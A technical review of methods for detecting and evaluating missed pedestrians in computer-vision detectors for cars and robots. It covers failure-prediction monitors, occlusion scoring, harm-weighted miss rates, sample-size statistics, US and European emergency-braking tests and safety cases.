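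Person recall is the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images the monitor accepted. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen unsafe image a worse score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Monitor | Learned from failures | AUROC, COCO | Person recall, COCO | Person recall, COCO-O average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
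| GRAM | No | 52.5 | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| ViM | No | 53.3 | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| KNN | No | 54.3 | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| DINO-MLP | Yes | – | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | Yes | 92.9 | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the novelty detectors did little better than guessing, as the findings on size and occlusion would suggest. But they were trained only on safe images, while KGFP was trained on examples of failure, so KGFP's lead of almost 40 points in AUROC reflects both the failure labels and its design. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and consider DINO-MLP a fairer comparison.

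The angle itself seems to contribute little. Replacing it with an ordinary classifier lowered person recall only from 84.5 to 83.7 per cent. DINO's contribution is harder to judge, because none of the tested versions was trained on failure labels using YOLOv8's features alone.

All the person recall figures apply at a 5% false positive rate, meaning that the monitor rejects 5% of safe images. If 40 of 100 images are safe, the monitor wrongly rejects two of them. It might also reject 45 of the 60 unsafe images, for a total of 47. The false positive rate excludes those 45, so it doesn't show how often a car would have to slow down or call for help.

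KGFP did much worse on COCO-O. Even in the images that KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 missed about two-thirds of the people. The paper's conclusion, however, claims 85 per cent recall on "novel visual domains" too. In bad weather, the condition most relevant to driving, KGFP raised person recall from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent.

Zimmermann and colleagues had expected unfamiliar images to trigger a warning by default, since two unrelated vectors of 64 numbers are usually almost at right angles. The low recall on COCO-O shows that this does not happen reliably. KGFP still ranked the COCO-O images fairly well, with an AUROC of 80.3, but the threshold from ordinary photographs no longer suited them. An engineer could set a new threshold using labelled images from the new setting, or add a novelty detector such as ViM, which reached a person recall of 34.1 per cent on sketches, compared with 29.5 per cent for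 KGFP.

### Does the monitor only recognise crowds?

The label "any person missed" depends heavily on how many people an image contains. The COCO test images contain 10,777 people, or four per image on average. If YOLOv8 found each person independently with a probability of 64.3 per cent, it would find everyone in 64 per cent of images with one person, 17 per cent of images with four ($0.643^4$) and 1 per cent of images with ten. A monitor could therefore achieve a good AUROC by recognising crowds.

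Person recall is harder to inflate this way, but rejecting crowds still raises it because people in crowds tend to be smaller and more occluded. If everyone were equally easy to detect, person recall would stay at 64.3 per cent. The invented test set below has the same average number of people and the same overall recall as the real one.

| | Images of one person | Images of seven people |
|---|---|---|
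| Share of images | 50% | 50% |
| People found | 90% | 61% |
| Images with no miss | 90% | 3% |

A monitor that rejects every image of seven people and accepts all others would have an AUROC of 94, person recall of 90 per cent among the accepted images, and a rejection rate of only 3 per cent on safe images. All three figures are better than KGFP's, but this monitor has no information about whether the detector missed anyone in a particular image.

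The example doesn't prove that KGFP works this way. DINO-MLP's results are some evidence against it, because DINO's description probably distinguishes a crowd from a portrait, yet DINO-MLP reached only 69.1 per cent. But YOLOv8's feature maps contain much more direct information about the number and size of people.

To test how much of KGFP's score could be explained by crowding, an engineer could train a simple baseline, a logistic regression on the same failure labels that uses only the number of people YOLOv8 detects and the heights of their boxes. A second version could use the true number and sizes from the dataset's annotations, which a deployed monitor would not have. If KGFP did no better than these baselines, its features and DINO's description would add nothing useful.

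Three further tests would hold the crowd constant or remove it:

- In images with exactly one labelled person, the label depends only on whether the detector found that person. This is also the case in which a miss leaves no other person in the output.
- For each range of height and visible fraction, the evaluator can calculate what share of the missed people were in images that the monitor rejected. Occluded COCO and Separated COCO already identify many of the hidden people in these photographs.
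- The 2,693 test images appear to be the ones that contain people. The other 2,307 COCO validation images would show how often KGFP raises an alarm when there is nobody to miss.

The label is also the same whether the detector misses a spectator in a stadium or a child in front of a car. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that the label may be too coarse, and suggest predicting the number of misses or their positions instead.

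### Monitors that use the detector's own layers

Two other monitors from 2026 use only the detector's internal features, so they don't need to run a second large network. Internal features are a promising source of evidence. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, adding them made wrong boxes easier to identify in 15 of 16 tests, though those tests didn't cover misses.

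*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) uses features from four stages of the detector's network. The monitor averages each feature over the whole image, then learns how much weight to give each stage when predicting whether the detector missed any vehicle or person. Unlike KGFP, it was trained on images that the detector had not trained on. The table compares its AUROC with those of two simpler monitors, one based on the detector's confidence scores and one based only on the detector's last stage.

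| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last stage only | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 85.4 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 73.5 | 79.3 | 84.2 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 79.8 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 70.1 | 69.7 | 71.6 |

LFA had the highest AUROC in every test, but on BDD100K, the larger and more varied dataset, its lead over confidence scores was small. A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee better warnings at a particular threshold. With DETR on KITTI, LFA failed to flag 21 per cent of the images with missed objects, compared with 6 per cent for the monitor that used only the last stage.

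With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, LFA flagged 97 per cent of the images in which the detector missed an object. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) implies that about 69 per cent of its warnings were correct. The paper doesn't give the share of test images with a miss. If that share was also about 69 per cent, a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would have done just as well.

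Averaging over the whole image makes one small pedestrian hard to register. If she covers 10 of the 6,400 cells in an 80 by 80 map, doubling a feature's value in those cells changes its average by about 0.2 per cent. A busy street changes the average far more, so LFA may also respond mainly to how crowded or difficult a scene is. Keser and Knoll attribute some false alarms to missing labels and suggest that they reveal gaps in perception. But in their two examples the detector had found the unlabelled vehicles and bicycle, so those objects did not justify an alarm.

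*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a detector that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It summarises each feature by its mean, spread, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The maximum can preserve a strong response to one small object that an average would hide. A small network then processes these summaries over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. A frame counts as a failure only if the detector missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. This label suits driving better than one that covers the whole scene.

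TRIM's AUROC was 70.4, compared with 68.6 for the same monitor using a single frame. When Yatbaz and colleagues set it to catch 95 per cent of failures, it also raised false alarms on 75.9 per cent of the frames without a failure. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a failure. At this setting, TRIM would flag about 870 of those and 3,870 of the others, or 79 per cent of all frames. About 18 per cent of its alarms would be correct, barely more than the 15 per cent expected from flagging frames at random. Setting it to catch 90 per cent of failures would reduce the false alarm rate to 64.2 per cent, and setting it to catch 50 per cent would reduce the rate to 23.9 per cent.

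A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 43.6. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with failures tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest score. This supports the concern that the number of objects strongly affects any label based on a single miss.

### Looking for body parts

A second detector could find some of the people the first one misses, but two similar detectors often miss the same people. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the second detector on eight kinds of body part, including heads, torsos, hands and feet. The monitor compares each detected part with the boxes of detected people, and warns that the main detector has probably missed someone if no box covers enough of the part. If a parked car hides a pedestrian from the waist down,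 for example, the main detector may miss her while the part detector finds her head and an arm, which also show where she is.

The researchers compared this monitor with one that used a second, independently trained person detector. The table shows how many of the COCO images with a missed person each monitor flagged.

| Main detector | Images with a miss | Flagged by second person detector | Flagged by part detector |
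|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 3,885 | 10% | 44% |
| YOLOX | 3,221 | 20% | 40% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3,903 | 3% | 42% |

Part detection found more failures in every case but also raised more false alarms. With FCOS, it flagged 6.3 per cent of the 7,806 images without a miss, compared with 0.7 per cent for the second person detector. Some of its advantage may therefore come from flagging more images overall. Schwaiger and colleagues also trained a single detector on people and parts together, which flagged 45 to 52 per cent of its own failures.

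This design suits occluded people better than small ones. The smallest people in the training data covered 2,247 square pixels, the area of a box around an upright pedestrian about 75 pixels tall. The researchers used the same minimum to select their test images. A pedestrian 34 pixels tall has a head about 4 pixels tall, so the part detector would probably miss that person too.

The method can also fail in crowds. In the first section's example of two overlapping pedestrians, the rear pedestrian's head lies inside the front pedestrian's box. The monitor would assign that head to the front pedestrian and give no warning that the rear one was missed.

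The monitors also differ in how much a warning, or the lack of one, changes the odds of a failure. If a monitor catches a share $c$ of failures and has a false alarm rate of $f$, a warning multiplies those odds by $c/f$, and no warning multiplies them by $(1-c)/(1-f)$.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Effect of a warning on the odds | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM, set to catch 95% | 95% | 75.9% | × 1.25 | × 0.21 |
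| TRIM, set to catch 50% | 50% | 23.9% | × 2.1 | × 0.66 |
| Part detector with YOLOX | 40% | 2.7% | × 15 | × 0.62 |
| Second person detector with YOLOX | 20% | 1.3% | × 15 | × 0.81 |

These figures come from different sensors, datasets and labels, so they can't be used to rank the monitors, but they do suggest different uses. A warning from the part detector is strong evidence that YOLOX missed someone, but the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that it didn't. With TRIM at the 95 per cent setting, the absence of a warning is fairly reassuring, but a warning is very little evidence of a miss.

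### Estimating occlusion from two distances

Estimating whether a detected pedestrian is partly hidden might also help a car, because the pedestrian may soon disappear from view. Onyenweaku and colleagues do this without occlusion labels by comparing two measures of the pedestrian's distance. The first is based on the height of the pedestrian's box, since people look smaller farther away. The second is the distance to the nearest point inside the box, taken from a network that estimates the distance to every visible surface.

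For a fully visible pedestrian, the distance estimated from the box height roughly matches the distance to the nearest surface in the box. In one KITTI image, the two distances were 10.5 and 10.7 metres. If a car hides the pedestrian's legs, the nearest surface in the box belongs to the car. For an occluded pedestrian in the same image, the box height gave 20.8 metres, while the nearest surface was 13.6 metres away.

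To rank people by occlusion, the method multiplies the nearest distance $d$ by the height of the box $h$:

$$\text{score} = d \cdot h$$

For visible people of the same real height, the product of distance and image height is the same at every distance, because doubling the distance halves the height in the image. A nearer surface in front of the person lowers this product. The method therefore doesn't need the camera's focal length.

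On KITTI, the score separated heavily occluded pedestrians from fully visible ones with an AUROC of 90.9, and partly occluded pedestrians from fully visible ones with an AUROC of 77.5. Heavily occluded pedestrians were farther away on average, but distance doesn't explain the 90.9, because the AUROC was still between 89.4 and 92.5 within each of three distance ranges.

The method can only score a person if the detector has drawn a box around them, so it can't reveal the people the detector missed, including 27 per cent of largely occluded pedestrians.

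Onyenweaku and colleagues haven't tested the monitor in dense crowds, where the nearest surface may belong to another person. On recordings from their own low-mounted robot, it did no better than flagging the smallest boxes. The distance network took about six seconds per image on a laptop processor.

### Calculating the risk from a missing detection

Miss rates offer another way to build a monitor. Instead of trying to recognise a miss in the image, the system can calculate how likely it is that someone is present even though the detector found nobody. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before looking, that a person is at a particular place, and $m$ the miss rate for a person who would appear there. If the detector never reports a person at an empty place, the probability after no detection is

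$$P = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1 - \pi)}$$

The table uses YOLOv8's miss rates on KITTI and a starting probability of 2 per cent.

| Visibility of a person at that place | Miss rate | Probability of a person after no detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 3% | 0.06% |
| Partly occluded | 10% | 0.20% |
| Largely occluded | 27% | 0.55% |
| Completely hidden | 100% | 2% |

When the detector reports nothing, a person is about nine times as likely to be present where a car would hide most of them as on open road. Where the camera cannot see at all, the lack of a detection does not change the probability that someone is there.

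The monitor can estimate the chance that the detector has missed a person without detecting anyone. For each place where a person could stand, it can calculate the person's height in pixels from the distance, and estimate from the positions of parked cars and walls how much of the person would be visible. It then looks up the miss rate for that height and visibility in the detector's test results. The prior probability that someone is standing there has to come from counts of how often people appear in such places.

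The calculation can also include warnings from another monitor. If the part detector's rates with YOLOX held at this location, a warning from it would raise the probability from 0.55 per cent to about 8 per cent. A warning from TRIM at its 95 per cent setting would raise it only to about 0.7 per cent.

Repeated frames are harder to include because misses in consecutive frames are probably correlated. A second frame with no detection would lower the 0.55 per cent to 0.15 per cent if the misses were independent, but could leave it almost unchanged if they are correlated.

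The miss rates must also be measured where the system will operate. When Onyenweaku and colleagues tested detectors trained on KITTI, which was filmed in Germany, with 350 street images from Lagos, average precision fell from 88.1 to 44.8. Miss rates measured on KITTI would probably be far too low for Lagos.

*SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to a four-legged robot that searches an area for hazardous objects. The robot maps the evidence for each small patch of ground. A detection counts as evidence of a hazard. The lack of a detection counts as evidence of safety only if the camera had a clear view and an object of the assumed size would have looked large enough to detect. This evidence gets full weight if the object would have been at least 40 pixels wide, and no weight at 18 pixels or below.

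For example, with a focal length of 500 pixels, an object 40 centimetres across is 40 pixels wide at 5 metres and 18 pixels wide at about 11 metres. The robot would therefore have to come within 5 metres of a patch before a missing detection counted fully. The system also gives less weight to images taken while the robot is moving fast, because they may be blurred. It limits the total evidence so that many similar views can't make it too confident.

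The researchers tested the effect of the assumed object size by placing eight objects, including bottles and cans, on a road. With an assumed radius of 20 centimetres, the robot found all eight in the main run and between six and eight in four others with different search settings. In a single run with an assumed radius of 1.2 metres, it found only four, even though its map showed 99.9 per cent of the accessible area as sufficiently observed. This illustrates the risk of assuming that objects are easier to detect than they are.

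## Judging reliability where a miss can cause harm

An overall miss rate gives every labelled person the same weight, so it depends mostly on the kinds of people who are most common in the test images. For example, if 900 people stand on distant pavements and 100 are in the car's path, the group on the pavements counts nine times as much as the group in the car's path.

| | Distant people missed | People in the path missed | Overall miss rate |
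|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Detector B | 45 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 6.5% |

Detector B has the better overall score, but it misses twice as many of the people the car could hit.

To take harm into account, an evaluator can calculate

$$H = \sum_i n_i m_i h_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of people in group $i$, $m_i$ is the group's miss rate and $h_i$ is the average harm from missing one of them. If a miss in the car's path does 100 times as much harm as a distant one, the total is 1,090 for detector A and 2,045 for detector B. Nobody knows the true ratio, but here the exact value hardly matters, because A is safer at any ratio above 4.5.

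In a harm-weighted total, a low miss rate in one group can offset a high one in another, so a safety claim needs a separate limit on the miss rate for each group.

### Sorting pedestrians by braking distance

Feifel and colleagues used braking distance to decide which pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images matter most. They took the 1,617 people they had judged clearly visible and picked out those close enough to be within the stopping distance of a car travelling at 30 km/h. That distance is

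$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + vt + d_s + d_v$$

Here $v$ is the speed (8.33 m/s), $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road (0.3, for a slippery surface), $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $t$ is the processing time (0.4 s). The last two terms are an added distance of 2 m and the 4 m from the car's rear axle to its front.

The car travels 3.3 metres before the brakes act and another 11.8 metres while braking. With the 6 added metres, the total is 21.1 metres. The paper gives 22 metres because it rounds the first two distances up to 4 and 12.

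An adult 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in these images. The researchers therefore called clearly visible people of at least 190 pixels "foreground" (348 people) and shorter ones "background" (1,269). The other 932 people stayed in the three groups for occlusion by scenery, by a crowd, or by both ("ambiguous").

The researchers also changed the matching rule. Under their basic rule, a box with an IoU above 0.5 counts only for the person it overlaps most. In a crowd, a clearly visible woman can then count as missed because her box overlaps the half-hidden man behind her slightly more. The revised rule counts her as found. One box can therefore match two people, which is acceptable for emergency braking but not for a system that has to count people.

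False detections also differ in how much they disrupt a car's driving. A second box on a real pedestrian is less disruptive than a box on an empty road. Feifel and colleagues separated boxes that were well centred on a person but the wrong size, and boxes that overlapped a person with an IoU of at least 0.25, from the remaining false detections, which they called "ghost detections".

### What the new categories changed

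Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. The table shows the mean log-average miss rate for each design. In the last column, the nine confidence thresholds are set by the number of ghost detections per image instead of all false positives.

| Design | Standard subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, ghost detections only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
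| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The standard scores closely follow the background scores because most of the people in the standard subset are far away. In the last column, FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last place to second and MDLA-UP-34 from second to last. The standard scores show a clear winner, but the confidence intervals for FPN-ResNet-50 and BGC-HRNet-w32 overlap, so these results don't show which of the two is better at finding nearby people.

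For each detector, the researchers then looked for a confidence threshold at which it missed no one in the foreground. They found one for 37 of the 44 detectors, and the other seven each missed one person even at 0.01. But the detector with the fewest ghost detections at its chosen threshold still produced 0.48 per image. At ten images per second, that is almost five ghost detections every second, unless later steps filter them out.

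The required threshold varied greatly even between detectors of the same design, so engineers have to set it for each trained network and check it on new images. Feifel and colleagues chose each threshold using the same 348 people on whom they counted the misses, which partly explains the perfect results.

### Who the foreground leaves out

Evaluating a detector only on nearby, clearly visible people can hide other hazards. The 190-pixel limit is based on an adult's height. A child 1.1 metres tall appears at least 190 pixels tall only within about 14 metres of the car, so the evaluation treats the same child 18 metres away as background, although the car needs about 21 metres to stop.

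The limit also applies to only one speed. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 44 metres, where an adult is a little under 100 pixels tall. Many people in the background group would then be within the stopping distance.

Occluded people are never classed as foreground, however close they are. A boy stepping out between two parked cars 10 metres ahead belongs to the scenery group until enough of his body is visible. Feifel and colleagues define safety-critical pedestrians as those who are neither distant nor highly occluded. That definition makes sense for finding inexcusable misses, but it would be dangerous to use it as a complete list of the people a car must not hit.

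A safer method is to decide who is safety-critical from their distance and possible path, and then report the results by visible fraction. The boy would count as safety-critical because he could be in front of the car within a second. His low visibility would help explain a miss, but the miss would still count. This method requires distance measurements, for example from lidar or a stereo camera. Feifel and colleagues also expect depth information to improve their categories.

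### Directing tests at risky conditions

Even with good categories, a test set may contain too few people in a dangerous situation to support any conclusion. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a procedure for finding such gaps. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, where a "slice" is a subgroup of images that share a risky condition, such as darkness.

1. Engineers list the conditions that could cause dangerous misses. A language model can suggest some that they have overlooked.
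2. They write a simple rule for recognising each condition. An image might count as dark if its average brightness is low.
3. They give each condition a weight. The weight rises with the severity of a miss, how often the condition occurs and the risk that people trust the system too much. It falls if the condition makes detection easy.
4. A program adds up the weights of the conditions present in each image.
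5. The engineers test the detector on the highest-scoring images.
6. They report the results and state which conditions had too few examples.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 street images with the smallest version of YOLOv8. Occlusion by vehicles had the highest weight (0.23), followed by darkness (0.19), small pedestrians (0.15), glare (0.11), crowds (0.08) and blur (0.05). An image with a crowd, a small pedestrian and an occluding vehicle scored 0.46, the highest score in the set.

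The main comparison is between the 200 highest-scoring images and 200 random ones. An image counted as a "critical failure" if the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it and at least one risky condition was present. Critical failures made up 34.0 per cent of the random sample and 98.5 per cent of the high-scoring one.

Most of this increase follows from how critical failures are defined. Of the 1,000 images, 634 scored zero, meaning they contained no recognised risky condition and could not count as critical failures. A typical random sample could therefore reach only about 37 per cent, even if the detector missed someone in every image. The random sample was already close to that limit, at 34.0 per cent.

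A more serious problem is that the program relied on YOLOv8's own boxes to identify small pedestrians, crowds and occlusion. If the detector found nobody in an image, the image could score only for darkness, blur or glare. The procedure therefore tended to overlook images in which the detector missed everyone. This may help explain why the miss rate was lower in the high-scoring images (87.3 per cent) than in the random ones (95.5 per cent). Both rates are very high, but they come from a tiny network working on shrunken images, not from the system in a production car.

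Hüger acknowledges the link between the detector and the selection, and recommends adding random images and a quota for each condition. Recognising the conditions from human labels, lidar or a different detector would also help.

The prototype was more useful for exposing gaps. The 1,000 images included two dark ones and three with glare. The selection included both dark images but none with glare, so the results provide almost no evidence about either condition. Hüger gave glare a low weight partly because it was rare in these images, but weighting conditions this way directs testing away from those with the least evidence. Estimates of how often a condition occurs should come from real driving, because the test set may underrepresent it.

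### How many encounters a claim needs

RISC reports which conditions have too few examples, but Hüger doesn't specify how many are enough. Statistics can provide a minimum. If a detector has a true miss rate of $m$ and encounters $n$ people independently, the probability that it misses none of them is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5 per cent:

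$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 encounters without a miss, the evaluator can claim a miss rate of at most about 1 per cent. If the detector misses someone, the evaluator needs more encounters to make the same claim. The table gives the approximate numbers.

| Claimed miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 30 | 46 | 61 |
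| At most 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| At most 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |

The evaluator has to choose the sample size in advance. If the detector misses someone and the engineers fix the cause, they need a new sample, because the old one is no longer an unbiased test of the repaired detector.

A good detector can fail such a test by chance. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 encounters without a miss. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. Manufacturers therefore need either a detector with a miss rate well below the one they claim, or a larger sample that allows for a few misses.

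Each subgroup needs its own 300 encounters. Five ranges of height and four of visibility make 20 subgroups, which need 6,000 encounters in total. If the evaluator wants to be 95 per cent confident that all 20 claims are true at once, each subgroup needs about 600 encounters, or 12,000 in total. Rare subgroups require especially large collections. If 2 per cent of pedestrians are both distant and heavily occluded, a random collection needs about 15,000 pedestrians to include 300 such people. Searching recordings for them, as RISC is meant to do, can greatly reduce the work.

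By this standard, the 348 foreground pedestrians in CityPersons are barely enough for one subgroup. If a detector found them all at a threshold set beforehand, the result could support a claim that its miss rate is at most 0.9 per cent. If the evaluator divided the same people by clothing, time of day or direction of movement, most of the groups would be too small.

A miss rate of 1 per cent may also be too high. If 1,000 cars each encounter ten people in a given subgroup every day, they will miss 100 of those people a day at that rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the misses last and what else in the car could detect those people.

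### Why frames are not encounters

A camera that records ten frames per second captures 30 frames of a pedestrian who is in view for three seconds. Ten such pedestrians provide 300 frames, but not 300 independent tests, because each person's appearance and surroundings barely change from one frame to the next.

Statisticians can adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size. For $n$ frames with $k$ frames per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between frames of the same person, it is

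$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same person, the 300 frames provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. If the detector misses none, the upper limit on its miss rate is then about 14 per cent. If all frames of one person always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be ten, the number of people, and the limit would be 26 per cent. Treating the frames as independent would give a limit of 1 per cent.

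Different people can also provide overlapping evidence. Fifty pedestrians filmed at the same crossing on the same sunny morning share a background, a camera angle and the position of the sun. The evaluator should therefore spread the encounters over many places and days, and treat each place or drive as one unit when calculating the uncertainty.

To count encounters, the evaluator also has to decide when to treat a whole encounter as a miss. Suppose two detectors each process 100 frames of a pedestrian at 10 frames per second, and each misses her in 10 of them. The first misses her in every tenth frame, and tracking software can easily bridge these gaps. The second misses her in ten consecutive frames, so it loses her for a full second despite having the same miss rate per frame.

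A miss can have a large effect on a car. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead. If the car needs 0.4 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s², a reasonable value for a dry road, it needs 19.3 metres to stop.

| First detection | Result |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Stops with 5.7 metres to spare |
| After one missed frame (0.1 s) | Stops with 4.3 metres to spare |
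| After ten missed frames (1 s) | Hits the pedestrian at 39 km/h |

The timing of the gap matters as well as its length. If the pedestrian had been visible from 80 metres away, a one-second miss at the start would have done no harm. An evaluator can therefore count an encounter as a miss if the detector did not reliably find the person while the car still had time to stop. "Reliably" needs a fixed definition, such as detection in two of three consecutive frames. The 300 encounters in the earlier calculation should be scored this way.

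### When nobody could have been seen in time

A car can hit a pedestrian even if its detector works perfectly, because a parked vehicle may hide the person until it is too late to stop. To distinguish this from a detector miss, an investigator needs to know when the person first became visible, when the detector first found them, and when the car had to start braking.

In the next example, a child runs out from behind a van and becomes visible when the car is 12 metres away. The reaction time and braking are the same as before.

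| Speed | Detected immediately | Detected 0.5 seconds late |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Stops with 3.7 metres to spare | Hits the child at 9 km/h |
| 50 km/h | Hits the child at 36 km/h | Hits the child at 50 km/h |

At 30 km/h, the late detection causes the collision. At 50 km/h, no camera-based detector could have prevented it, and the main cause is that the car was going too fast for what its camera could see. The late detection still makes the collision much worse, because the car hits the child before it starts to brake. An investigator who stopped after finding the collision unavoidable would overlook this second failure.

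A better detector could remove the half-second delay, but only a lower speed or a sensor with a different view would help while the child is hidden. After a real crash, the investigator can go through the recorded video frame by frame to find when the person first became visible, if the car saved the original images and not only the detector's boxes.

### Official tests with a hidden pedestrian

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2024, requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians. In one test scenario, a mannequin enters the road from behind a dummy vehicle on the right, and the car must not touch the mannequin.

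Carmakers asked NHTSA to loosen the standard by allowing contact at speeds of up to 10 km/h and by letting a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five out of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Under the five-out-of-seven rule, a car that hit the mannequin in one run out of five would have passed 85 per cent of the time.

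NHTSA did correct the hidden-pedestrian test. An industry group had calculated that a car 1.57 metres wide would normally have about 0.35 seconds to identify the mannequin and start braking, but only 0.15 seconds if the car and the dummy vehicle were both at the limits of their permitted positions. The agency confirmed that these permitted errors could reduce the gap between the side of the car and the dummy vehicle from the intended 1 metre to 0.75 metres. The revised rule sets the dummy vehicle farther away, so that at least 1 metre remains.

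These times allow few missed frames. At ten frames per second, 0.35 seconds covers three frames. The 0.4-second processing time that Feifel and colleagues assumed would be too long.

Most manufacturers have to comply by September 2029, but NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026) proposes moving the deadline to September 2031. Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal, and the public has 60 days after its official publication to comment. The agency reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

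The rule also faces a legal challenge from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case had been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule. The paper also cites the agency's original estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

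Ratings programmes also test pedestrian braking, although carmakers do not have to pass. The US government planned to add such a test to its programme for the 2026 model year, but Shepardson (2025) reported that it had postponed the change to 2027. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, already tests whether cars brake for a child hidden from view. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes a child-sized dummy running into the road while parked vehicles block the view and the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph (19 or 40 km/h) in daylight. The tests in the dark use an adult dummy.

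The European ratings programme Euro NCAP varies the point across the car's width where it would hit a pedestrian if it did not brake. Its *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019) includes scenarios in which an adult has crossed 25 or 75 per cent of that width at impact. At the same walking speed, the 25 per cent case leaves less time between the pedestrian entering the car's path and the impact.

Track tests check the whole chain from camera to brakes, while a miss rate measures only the detector. But they use a few mannequins in a few standard situations, so they provide little evidence about other people and places. Ten passes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent in the same scenario. The US rule is stricter than a fixed number of runs, because the agency can repeat a test as often as it likes and one valid failure is enough to fail the car. A car that failed 5 per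 cent of runs would have a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 in a row.

The US rule also requires a warning light when the braking system detects a malfunction or a blocked sensor, but this light does not monitor for missed pedestrians. NHTSA explains that tests of such lights usually create an obvious fault, for example by disconnecting the system's power. A detector that misses a child while its hardware works normally would not trigger the light in such a test.

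### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Manufacturers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and colleagues build one from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim such as "the car is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each with evidence.

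A narrow claim for a pedestrian detector might be: "In daylight in this city, at speeds up to 30 km/h, the detector misses at most 1 per cent of pedestrians who are at least 65 per cent visible, where a miss means not finding the person in time for the car to stop." The evidence might be 300 independent encounters without a miss. Applying that result to the road also needs justification, for instance evidence that the 300 people resemble those the car will meet.

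Bloomfield and colleagues recommend recording the reasons why a claim might not hold, which they call defeaters. Some defeaters are direct evidence that the claim is false. For example, if another recorded drive showed the detector missing 5 of 60 such pedestrians, a true miss rate of 1 per cent would be very unlikely. Others, such as their example of insufficient test coverage, only weaken the support for the claim. The table lists several defeaters that apply to missed objects.

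| Reason for doubt | How to address it |
|---|---|
| Annotators may have left out small people | Search a random sample of images in full |
| Many frames may show the same few people | Count separate people, places and days |
| Engineers set the threshold on the test images | Fix the threshold and test on new images |
| Matching may credit a badly placed box | Repeat the count with a stricter IoU |
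| The software has changed since the test | Repeat the test with the new version |

Some doubts will remain because the necessary data do not exist. The engineers then have to narrow the claim, for example by excluding people who are less than 65 per cent visible. The car will still encounter these people, so the safety case needs another claim to cover them, for instance that the car slows enough beside parked vehicles to stop for anyone who steps out. That claim needs its own evidence, including tests in which the detector finds the person late.
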